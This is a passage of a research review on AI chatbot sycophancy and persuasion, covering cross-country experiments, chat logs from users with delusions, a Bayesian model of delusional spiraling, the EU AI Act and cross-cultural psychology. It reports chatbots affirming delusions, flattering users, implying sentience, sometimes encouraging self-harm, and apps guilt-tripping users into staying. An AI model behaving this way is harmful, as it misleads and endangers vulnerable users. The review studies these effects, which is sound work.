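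Jungherr and Rauchfleisch analysed each country separately, but readers can calculate the differences between them from the published confidence intervals. On each of the six outcomes, the chatbot's effects in the US and the UK differ by at most about 1.3 standard errors, well short of statistical significance.

The researchers did report one contrast between the UK and the US. Saying that the campaign aimed to persuade generally made reactions more negative, but in the UK this effect was smaller on four outcomes when a chatbot, rather than a person, would make contact. None of the corresponding US results was statistically significant. The table shows how many points smaller the effect of persuasive intent was with a chatbot than with a person.

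| Outcome | US | UK | Gap between countries, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Perceived positive impact | 0.08 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Wish to avoid future campaigns | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Poor opinion of the organisation | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

All eight estimates point in the same direction, and none of the four gaps is statistically significant. The contrast therefore comes from testing each country separately and doesn't show that Britons and Americans reacted differently. These results give little reason to look for an explanation, such as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's suggestion that the UK's shorter, more tightly regulated campaigns might produce such a difference.

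In both the US and the UK, the riskier people considered AI, the more the chatbot increased their wish to avoid the campaign, by an extra 0.20 points for each point on the risk scale. Two countries could therefore differ in their average reaction simply because more people in one of them worry about AI.

### Foreign and domestic assistants

Giving everyone the same assistant also complicates the comparison, because it will be domestic for some participants and foreign for others. People might resist a foreign assistant even if they are no harder to persuade in general.

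Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested this with 403 US adults. Participants read about either "DiscoveryAI", supposedly from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", supposedly from a Chinese one. They then debated the AI for three rounds, either on whether some government surveillance is necessary or on whether social media makes people stupid. Both AIs were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's initial view.

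On average, people moved about 10 points towards the AI's position on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison, so this figure may overstate the AI's effect. But the researchers assigned the labels at random, and the label made no significant difference (*p* = 0.30).

The researchers also tested whether any effect of the label was too small to matter. They ruled out effects larger than 0.28 standard deviations (about 5 points, or half the average movement), but a smaller effect, such as 2 or 3 points, remains possible.

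Before the conversation, people trusted the assistant less to be honest and well-meaning when it was labeled as Chinese (*d* = 0.26), but they considered it just as competent. As in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Orchinik and Rand, this difference in trust did not lead to a matching difference in influence.

Liu and colleagues found that people high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's nation is exceptional and insufficiently recognised, changed their minds less whichever label they saw (*p* = 0.03). The researchers had expected the Chinese label to provoke particular resistance in this group, not a general effect, so the result needs to be confirmed. If it holds, a country where more people have this trait could seem resistant to foreign AI when its people are equally resistant to domestic AI.

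The experiment did not directly test how people in China, India or Brazil respond to an American assistant. Researchers could repeat it in each country with a domestic label, a foreign label and a neutral conversation to measure separately how easily an AI persuades people and how much the assistant's origin matters.

### Missing regions and missing sycophancy tests

Of the experiments compared here, only the one by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested different versions of an assistant in Latin America, East Asia and an Arab country. It included Brazil, Japan and Egypt, but did not measure persuasion or sycophancy. Nigeria took part only in the first study, in which everyone used the same chatbot, so it has no treatment effect to compare with those in other countries.

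*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and Cheng and colleagues both recruited only Americans, so their sycophancy results can't show whether flattery affects people differently across countries. The prepared replies in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments would be a useful starting point for a comparison, because translators could give every country nearly the same text. Researchers would also have to add a neutral reply and choose dilemmas that people in each country consider about equally serious, since breaking a promise to an uncle, for example, may matter much more in some countries than in others.

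A study would need about 1,570 people in each country, split between a sycophantic and a neutral reply, to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two countries. A study of ten countries would need nearly 16,000 people, about a fifth as many as took part in the *Levers* experiments on political persuasion.

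## Studying minors, people in crisis and heavy users

Nearly all the experimental evidence on sycophancy and persuasion comes from paid adult volunteers. Public concern centres on other groups, such as teenagers, people in a mental health crisis and people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. Researchers have hardly ever randomly assigned people in these groups to a sycophantic assistant. Most of the evidence about them comes from chat logs, case reports, surveys, long trials with ordinary adults and mathematical models.

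### Why experiments leave these groups out

An experiment on susceptibility in people with delusions would have to give some of them a chatbot that affirms their delusions, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that. Someone in an acute crisis may also be unable to give valid consent. To study minors, researchers usually need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot about their family may not want to ask their parents for permission, so studies may underrepresent them.

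Recruitment is difficult too. Online panels generally admit only adults, and few of their members will have any given condition. If 1% have it, researchers must screen about 40,000 people to find 400. Even then, comparing them with 400 others would reliably detect only a large difference in susceptibility. Heavy users are easier to find, but researchers can't recreate months of heavy use in a short study.

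Ethics committees do approve trials that may help people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with a waiting list. Researchers could similarly recruit people who already use a sycophantic assistant and switch a random half to a less sycophantic version. This would measure the effect of sycophancy without exposing anyone to more of it than before.

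### Chat logs from people with delusions

Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The sample of users is small, and three of them account for 57% of the messages. Dupré (2026) reported the results for Futurism in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

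The researchers looked for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised a survey on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants. They also obtained chat logs from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, that they could not easily process or that showed no evidence of delusions.

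An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message for 28 features. On average across users, the chatbot endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of its messages, while users expressed one in 15.5% of theirs. The 29.4% is a share of all the chatbot's messages, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbot agreed when a user had just expressed a delusion.

Human raters checked 20 messages for each feature. The last column shows the number of Gemini-flagged messages that a majority of raters confirmed.

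| Chatbot behaviour | Share of its messages | Flagged messages confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, because the raters rejected most of the flagged messages. Moore and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for overall sycophancy, with more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another.

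The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The safeguards therefore sometimes failed, although these percentages describe very few people, since only three users wrote more than four such messages.

### What logs can show without a comparison group

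Logs like these show that a chatbot can endorse a delusion over a long period, and in what order things happened. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn it romantic.

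To find out whether the chatbots treated these 19 people unusually, researchers would need logs from people who used the same models just as heavily but weren't harmed. If those people also received praise in 65% of replies, praise alone couldn't explain why only some users developed delusions.

The missing comparison matters especially for mental illness. For 15 of the 19 users, Gemini flagged more than four messages that mentioned a diagnosis, including self-diagnoses, and for 16 it flagged more than four that expressed loneliness or isolation. But people who write thousands of personal messages have many opportunities to mention either. Without similar counts for other heavy users, these figures don't show that illness or isolation made anyone more susceptible. Researchers also can't use the logs to compare users by age or gender, because only four participants gave any demographic information.

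### Who gets counted as a case

Case reports have a similar problem. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. All 38 were psychiatric patients because the reviewers searched psychiatric records. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases counted by the Human Line Project, which hears only about cases that somebody recognises and reports.

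Suppose that 1% of 100,000 users have a psychiatric condition, and that they make up 40 of 100 reported cases of delusions. The apparent risk is 40/1,000 = 4% for these users and 60/99,000 = 0.06% for everyone else, so users with the condition seem about 66 times as likely to develop delusions.

Now suppose that half of cases are reported if the person has the condition, perhaps because they already see a psychiatrist, and 5% are reported if the person does not have it. The true numbers are then as follows.

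| | With the condition | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Reported cases | 40 | 60 |
| Share of cases reported | 50% | 5% |
| Actual cases | 80 | 1,200 |
| Actual risk | 8% | 1.2% |

The risk is now about 6.6 times as high, not 66 times. People with the condition are still at much greater risk, but they make up only 6% of actual cases, compared with 40% of reported ones. A safety measure that covered only them would miss most of the people harmed.

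Reporting could also make the ratio too low. If doctors tend to blame a patient's delusions on an existing illness and never ask about chatbots, cases among people with the condition will be under-reported, and the true ratio will be above 66.

Even an accurate ratio of 6.6 would not measure susceptibility alone, because it also reflects exposure. If people with the condition spent three times as long talking to chatbots, and risk rose in proportion to time, their risk per hour would be only 2.2 times as high. Some of that remaining difference could come from the chatbot's replies, since a sycophantic chatbot would affirm more unusual beliefs for users who mention more of them.

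### Long trials with ordinary adults

Long trials can measure changes that would not show up in a single conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned each participant to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

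The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. The first version had reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, although less so among heavy users. Given the revised results, that finding is too weak to rely on.

The trial's best-known results concern differences between participants:

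- **Time of use:** People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less.
- **Attachment:** People with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier.
- **Trust:** People who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it.
- **Gender:** Women socialised somewhat less with other people than men did by the end of the trial.

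None of these results shows a difference in susceptibility. The researchers did not randomly assign how long people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it can't account for someone who becomes lonely after a break-up in the second week and starts chatting more.

The results for attachment and gender come from a trial in which everyone used a chatbot, so they can't show whether women would have socialised less than men anyway. Fang and colleagues also compared voices and topics, not levels of sycophancy, so even an interaction between gender and voice would not have shown who is more susceptible to flattery.

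In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. The chatbot had no significant average effect on people's social health or relationships. But people who more strongly desired social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more.

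This suggests that people who want company may respond more strongly, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers didn't randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, and people may misjudge how the chatbot affected their relationships. With 183 participants, the trial could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, or a difference in effect of about 0.8 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

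The newer three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did vary how sycophantic the AI was, but it was too small to rule out moderate differences between people with strong and weak social ties. Heavy use by itself isn't a sign of susceptibility, since in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* an ordinary AI moderated frequent users' decisions more than other people's.

### Adolescents and older adults

Moore and colleagues cite US surveys in which 13% of teenagers said they used generative AI for emotional support, 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship, and 42% said that they or someone they knew had had an AI companion in the past year. The survey questions differ too much to compare these figures with each other, or with the 16% of US adults who said they had used AI for social companionship. The surveys show that many teenagers use chatbots for personal matters, but they don't show whether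 a sycophantic reply affects a 15-year-old more than a 40-year-old.

Simulations are a poor substitute for that comparison. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, created a virtual class of 20 students who sometimes took their problems to a chatbot. In all ten versions of the class, an affirming chatbot left students less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than having no chatbot did. But the rules of the simulation made this result more likely. Confiding in a friend or keeping a worry to oneself always increased a student's self-reliance, while a second AI model determined how each chatbot conversation affected it.

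The simulation used no observations of adolescents. The simulated students could send the chatbot only three fixed messages, and Tamai and Dan state that their results do not measure effects on people. Researchers could use the simulation to decide what to look for in a real classroom, such as whether students who turn to a chatbot confide less in friends.

Researchers could run a low-risk experiment with adolescents. With their parents' permission, students could read prepared replies to an imaginary quarrel about a borrowed bicycle, including a neutral reply for comparison, and the researchers could explain the purpose right afterwards. Having adults read the same replies would show whether age alone makes much difference in an ordinary dispute, though the result might not apply to teenagers in a crisis.

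Older adults can join most online studies, but those who do are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. People with dementia are unlikely to take part. The Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues found a smaller persuasive effect on older people, but even if that difference is real, it may not apply to those who rarely go online. None of the long trials above focused on older people. To fill this gap, researchers would have to recruit older people through places such as clinics and community centres, and record their experience with computers and any memory problems.

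### How a rational user can become certain of something false

Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask whether people must reason badly for a sycophantic chatbot to delude them. In the model, a user is trying to decide between two claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. The first is true, but she starts out thinking that each is equally likely. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

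1. The user states an opinion. The more strongly she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
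4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

At first, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She knows that a fact supporting the false claim turns up 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is not, so each such fact multiplies her odds on the claim by 1.5. One such reply raises her confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She is now more likely to state the false claim in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will support it again. Once she has heard 12 more facts for the false claim than for the true one, her odds are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of it.

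Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot, and the model's settings imply a rate below 1%. The rate was significantly higher when the chatbot was sycophantic in just 10% of rounds, and it reached 50% when the chatbot was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made up facts at random misled fewer users, so false information alone doesn't explain the result.

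Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which of two facts to report. If the user states the false claim, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting it, so the chatbot can report a supporting fact 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would report one only 40% of the time.

The researchers then gave the user an accurate understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, but left her to work out during the conversation how often this one was sycophantic. She became certain of the false claim much less often than before, but at many levels of sycophancy she still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that chose which true facts to present misled her more than one that made facts up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

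Probability theory limits this informed user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim to at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that she considers equally likely. The model therefore gives much more reason to worry about users who think the chatbot is impartial than about users who understand its bias. Real users may fall in between, since people can know that chatbots flatter and still trust a particular reply.

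The model shows that people who reason well can also develop delusions in this way. This fits the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. But the risk in the model still depends on the user's initial belief. A user who starts with a 10% belief in the false claim needs 17 more facts for it than against it to become 99% sure, instead of 12. At first, she also states the false claim in only about one round in ten, so the chatbot has fewer chances to support it.

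Groups could therefore differ greatly in how often they become deluded, even if everyone reasons the same way and each fact changes everyone's odds by the same factor. People who already suspect that someone is watching them would receive more support for that suspicion, which is a difference in exposure. People who talk to the chatbot for longer would have more time to become deluded.

Isolation could also make people more susceptible, because someone with few other sources of information has less to correct a false belief. The model's user learns only from the chatbot, while most people also hear from friends, family and the news. The model can't show how large any of these differences are in practice, because Chandra and colleagues chose plausible settings rather than estimating them from real users.

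### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system has "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting the behaviour" of such a person and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

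The Act covers some of the groups discussed here better than others. Children and older people fall under age. Disability includes long-term mental impairments, so a chronic psychotic disorder would probably qualify, but a first crisis in someone with no previous illness might not. The list doesn't mention loneliness or heavy use. It does include people in a specific social or economic situation, and the Act's introduction gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples.

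The Act does not require any particular experiment or statistical test. To show that a chatbot distorts children's behaviour, a regulator could rely on a treatment effect among children, without comparing them with adults. A comparison would help to show that the chatbot exploits a vulnerability due to age. Suppose a companion app makes users feel guilty when they try to leave. Moore and colleagues cite other researchers who have found this type of tactic in such apps. If it keeps 13-year-olds online for an extra 40 minutes and adults for 5, the company will find it hard to argue that age is irrelevant.

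If the message kept both groups online an extra 20 minutes, a case under this provision would be harder to make. The regulator could still argue that the same 20 minutes do more harm to a child who should be asleep. It could also rely on Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques whatever the user's age or health.

Because harm only has to be reasonably likely, regulators can act before enough people have suffered for a statistical comparison. Chat logs and case reports can help show that a company should have foreseen the harm, even though they can't establish how susceptible a group is. Companies could provide stronger evidence from their own product tests. A company that had randomly given some users a less sycophantic version could compare the effects on teenagers and adults without recruiting anyone new.

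## Predicting users' responses from cross-cultural psychology

Psychologists have compared how people in different countries respond to pressure, praise and requests since long before AI assistants existed. It is tempting to fill the gaps in the AI experiments with their results. For example, someone might argue that Japanese people conform more than Americans, so Japanese users will give in more easily to an assistant. That argument needs four premises:

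1. People in the two countries respond differently to flattery, agreement or pressure from other people.
2. The difference belongs to the people, not to the particular situations that psychologists studied.
3. Users respond to an assistant as they would to the relevant kind of person, such as a friend, an expert or a group of peers.
4. The response that psychologists measured is the one that matters with an assistant.

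An argument like this is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. If each of the four premises independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%. Even if a premise is false, the prediction could still be right for some other reason.

### Conformity to a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but the other people in the room were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, participants in his best-known series gave that answer too 37% of the time.

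Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries. On average, group pressure raised errors by 0.92 standard deviations. The effect was larger in collectivist countries, where people are expected to put the goals of their family or group ahead of their own. This difference appeared with each of the three surveys Bond and Smith used to rate countries from individualist to collectivist.

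One of the surveys scores countries on individualism from roughly 0 to 100. After adjustment for differences between the experiments, the effect was 0.007 standard deviations larger for each point lower a country scored. The United States scores 91 and Japan 46, so the predicted effect is about 0.3 standard deviations larger in Japan.

These results come closer to measuring susceptibility than most cross-cultural comparisons do. Without group pressure, people in almost every country tested judged the lines nearly perfectly, so their error rate under pressure approximates the effect of the pressure, and a gap between countries approximates a difference in that effect.

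But the evidence is thin outside the United States, where 97 of the 133 experiments were run. Ten of the 17 countries had only one experiment each. The experiments are also old, with a median publication year of 1968. In the American experiments, the effect shrank by about 0.008 standard deviations a year, or 0.32 over 40 years, which is as large as the predicted gap between the United States and Japan.

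It is also unsafe to assume that the trend continues to the present. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter from a group that promotes reproducible research, describes a close replication by Franzen and Mader (2023). Their Swiss participants gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time, almost as often as Asch's participants did. They also conformed on political opinions, where no answer was obviously wrong.

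The straightforward prediction is that AI users in collectivist countries yield more to an assistant that contradicts them. This concerns persuasion, not sycophancy.

An assistant also acts alone, whereas Bond and Smith studied pressure from groups. In Asch's experiments, participants erred about 4% of the time against a single opponent, compared with 32% against three. An assistant that keeps giving a wrong answer may therefore exert little of that pressure, although it could influence people in other ways, such as by seeming knowledgeable.

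### Praise, requests and advertisements

The research closest to flattery concerns self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself in a favourable light. *In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement* (Heine and Hamamura, 2007) combined studies with more than 33,000 participants. Across 91 comparisons, Westerners self-enhanced more than East Asians by an average of 0.84 standard deviations, and East Asians self-enhanced more in only three. Within each group, the average bias was 0.87 for Westerners and −0.01 for East Asians.

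The result depends partly on the method. East Asians did rate themselves above average when asked to compare themselves with an average person. Heine and Hamamura consider this method flawed because people tend to rate almost any individual, not only themselves, above the group's average. Other psychologists took the same studies as evidence that self-enhancement is universal. *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?*, a reply, objects that they ignored conflicting results from other methods. On tests of implicit self-esteem, which measure how quickly people associate themselves with positive words, East Asians and Westerners did not differ significantly.

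If people enjoy praise because they want to think well of themselves, an assistant's praise should affect East Asian users less. But most of these studies measured how people see themselves when nobody is flattering them. People who start with a modest view of themselves also have more room to raise it, so the same finding can support the opposite prediction.

Research on requests suggests that the most effective tactic may differ between countries. In *Compliance with a Request in Two Cultures*, Cialdini, Wosinska and colleagues (1999) asked students in the United States and Poland how willing they would be to take part in an unpaid survey. Some first considered how often they had agreed to such requests themselves, and others how often their peers had. Both considerations mattered in both countries, but students' own record mattered more in the United States and their peers' record more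 in Poland. An assistant might therefore persuade Americans better by reminding them of what they said earlier, and Poles better by telling them what most people do, though the results don't show that either group is more persuadable overall.

Culture may also affect how well emotional and factual appeals work. Ng, See and Cheung combined 133 samples from 22 countries, totaling 29,338 people, in *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes*. Emotional appeals worked better than factual ones in collectivist societies, while the two worked about equally well in individualist ones. This supported only half of the researchers' reasoning, since they had also argued that factual appeals should work better in individualist societies.

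These studies compared emotional appeals with factual ones, so their results can't show which societies are easier to persuade. Suppose both kinds of message move people by 8 points in an individualist country, while in a collectivist country emotional messages move people by 6 points and factual messages by 3. Emotional messages work better than factual ones only in the collectivist country, but both kinds move people less there.

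Advertising researchers have tested whether messages are more persuasive when they match local values, such as personal success in one country and family harmony in another. Hornikx and O'Keefe (2009), in *Adapting Consumer Advertising Appeals to Cultural Values*, found that adapted advertisements were slightly more persuasive on average, with a correlation of about 0.07 (*d* of roughly 0.15). According to *The effectiveness of adapting advertising appeals to cultural values*, a thesis that builds on this work, adaptation helped most when the appeals concerned individualism or collectivism.

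Even this small gain is unreliable. Janssen and Hornikx (2019) found that such adaptation made advertisements neither more persuasive nor more likeable to Dutch participants, which fits other results from Western Europe. *Cultural Value Adaptation in Advertising is Effective, But Not Dependable* (2023), a meta-analysis of 25 years of experiments, concludes that adaptation works, but not dependably. Health messages may benefit somewhat more. *Effects of Cultural Tailoring on Persuasion in Cancer Communication* (2016) reports a correlation of 0.12 across 58 comparisons, or a *d* of about 0.24.

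Judging by these studies, an AI assistant would be slightly more persuasive if it adapted its arguments to local values. If it adapted better for some countries than for others, people in those countries would receive more persuasive messages, which is a difference in exposure rather than susceptibility.

The findings can support opposite predictions about whether users in a country such as Japan are more or less susceptible. Research on conformity suggests that a Japanese user would yield more than an American to an assistant that disagrees, while research on self-enhancement suggests that the Japanese user would care less about its praise. Du and colleagues' proposal that collectivist settings encourage sycophancy as a sign of loyalty could instead imply that Japanese users care more about praise.

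### Is the difference in the people or in the situation?

Studies in Japan show that conformity can depend heavily on the situation. Bond and Smith describe an experiment by Frager (1970) in which Japanese students in a group of strangers conformed less than Americans had in a similar experiment. Williams and Sogon (1984) found much more conformity among friends, with one of the largest effects in Bond and Smith's collection (*d* = 3.11).

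One explanation is that people in collectivist cultures distinguish more sharply between members of their own group and outsiders. They could see an assistant as either. A user who has confided in it for a year may treat it almost as a friend, while someone trying it for the first time in a paid study may treat it as a stranger. The effect of nationality could therefore differ between such studies and everyday use.

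Heine and Hamamura found that people of East Asian descent living in the West fell between the other two groups, with an average self-enhancing bias of 0.52. This bias therefore seems to depend on where people live as well as where their families came from, although people who emigrate may have been different to begin with.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a much broader test, repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, giving each experiment to about half of its 125 samples. It reproduced 15 of the 28 findings. Effects varied little from sample to sample, and the standard deviation of the true effects exceeded 0.2 in only one experiment and was around 0.1 or less in most of the others. Samples from Western, rich and democratic countries gave much the same results as the rest.

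If the effect of sycophancy varied this little between countries (a standard deviation of 0.1), two countries picked at random would typically differ by about 0.14. By the formula for interactions, researchers would need a total of about 6,400 people across the two countries to detect that difference reliably.

Part of this uniformity arises because nearly half of the original findings failed to replicate, and an effect that is close to zero everywhere can't vary much. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *The Moderating Role of Culture in the Generalizability of Psychological Phenomena*, argue that the project was poorly suited to finding cultural differences. Its organisers mostly did not choose tasks that theory predicted would vary by culture, and comparing Western samples with all the others grouped together countries that have little in common.

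*Many Labs 2* can't refute Bond and Smith's result, because its 28 experiments did not include Asch's line task or any test of flattery. But it does make large national differences a poor default assumption for effects that nobody has compared between countries, such as the effect of a sycophantic assistant.

### Country scores and individual users

Many predictions about culture rely on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose individualism scores are the ones used above for the United States and Japan. He analysed about 117,000 questionnaires that employees of a multinational company, IBM, had filled in between 1967 and 1973. His original four dimensions were:

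- **Individualism:** how far people define themselves by their own goals and achievements instead of by their group.
- **Power distance:** how far people accept that power is unequally distributed.
- **Uncertainty avoidance:** how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity.
- **Masculinity:** how far a society favours competition and success over care and quality of life.

Only individualism predicted conformity in Bond and Smith's analysis. The effect to expect from power distance depends on the role that users give the assistant. A user from a country high in power distance might defer to an assistant they see as an expert but expect flattery from one they see as a servant. Du and colleagues point out that an assistant has no fixed rank and that its role can change from one message to the next.

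Critics question whether the scores describe countries accurately. McSweeney (2002), in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences*, argues that IBM's staff were not typical of their countries and notes that some samples were tiny, with only 37 respondents in the first survey in Pakistan. The ranking of countries also depends on the survey. Among the countries in Bond and Smith's analysis, Hofstede's individualism scores correlate at only 0.55 with those from a later survey of business employees.

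Popular contrasts, such as the one that puts the United States and Japan at opposite poles, may also be wrong. In *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002) combined studies that measured individualism and collectivism in individuals. They found that European Americans were less collectivist than most other groups, but not less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans.

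Even accurate scores would describe countries, and Hofstede warned against applying them to individuals. A pattern among country averages need not hold among the people in each country. Suppose schools in one country teach collectivism and conformity more than schools in another, so people there are, on average, more collectivist and conform more. Within each country, the most collectivist people might still conform no more than their neighbours. Predicting one person's behaviour from the country pattern is called the ecological fallacy.

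The overlap between countries is a separate problem. If two equally large groups have the same spread of scores, and country explains a share *v* of the total variance, the gap between their averages is

*d* = 2 × √(*v* / (1 − *v*))

If country explains 5% of the variance, *d* = 2 × √(0.05 / 0.95) = 0.46. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring country scores above a random person from the lower-scoring one is Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Here that chance is 63%, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ.

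| Variance explained by country | *d* | Person from the higher-scoring country scores higher | Correct guesses of a person's country from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 56% of pairs | 54% |
| 5% | 0.46 | 63% of pairs | 59% |
| 15% | 0.84 | 72% of pairs | 66% |

The last row matches the gap in self-enhancement between Westerners and East Asians, which is large by the standards of psychology. Even so, if each Westerner were paired with an East Asian, the East Asian would self-enhance more in 28% of pairs.

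Even a real, well-measured difference in values between countries can be almost useless for predicting who is more susceptible, because the predicted difference in susceptibility can be much smaller. Suppose two countries differ by 0.46 standard deviations in collectivism, and each standard deviation of collectivism makes an assistant's effect on a person 0.1 standard deviations larger. The predicted difference between the countries is then 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.046 standard deviations, and detecting it reliably would take about 59,000 people.

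Researchers can avoid much of the error in predicting from country alone by measuring each participant's values. In the experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, students' personal individualism or collectivism explained most of the difference between Poland and the United States. A developer who adjusted an assistant by country alone would misjudge many individualist Poles and collectivist Americans.

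### Do people respond to a computer as they do to a person?

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know computers aren't people. This view became known as "computers are social actors". If it is right, findings about how people respond to flattery and pressure from each other should also apply to AI assistants.

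*Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) is a well-known test of flattery from computers. In it, 41 people played a guessing game with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral comments. The flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did.

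With about 14 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects above one standard deviation. It also had no human flatterer, so Fogg and Nass compared their results with earlier research on flattery between people. This showed that flattery from a computer has effects in the same direction as flattery from a person, but not that the effects are as large.

Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004), in *Experience as a Moderator of the Media Equation*, repeated the test with 158 Australian students. Only those with a lot of computer experience responded to flattery as Fogg and Nass had described. If that pattern holds for AI assistants, users in two countries could respond differently to flattery because those in one have used computers for longer, even if their attitudes to flattery are the same.

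*Cross-Cultural Studies of the Computers Are Social Actors Paradigm* (Katagiri, Nass and Takeuchi, 2001) tested whether Americans and Japanese people differ in how they return help from a computer. Americans mainly helped the computer that had helped them, while Japanese participants also helped another computer that seemed to belong to the same group. This is the most direct evidence that a cultural habit can carry over to machines. But the study concerns returning favours rather than susceptibility to sycophancy or persuasion, and people may see a desktop computer from around 2000 very differently from an assistant that converses fluently.

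More recent results cast doubt on the general theory. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers*, repeated a classic experiment in which people were more polite about a computer when they evaluated it on that computer than on a different one. She did not find the effect and suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, social responses to assistants could fade as people get used to them, and fade sooner in countries that adopted them earlier.

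In *Children Conform, Adults Resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) ran a version of Asch's experiment with small humanoid robots. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to a group of robots, while children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. This is evidence against using Bond and Smith's results to predict how adults respond to AI. However, a language model can give reasons for its answer, which the robots did not do.

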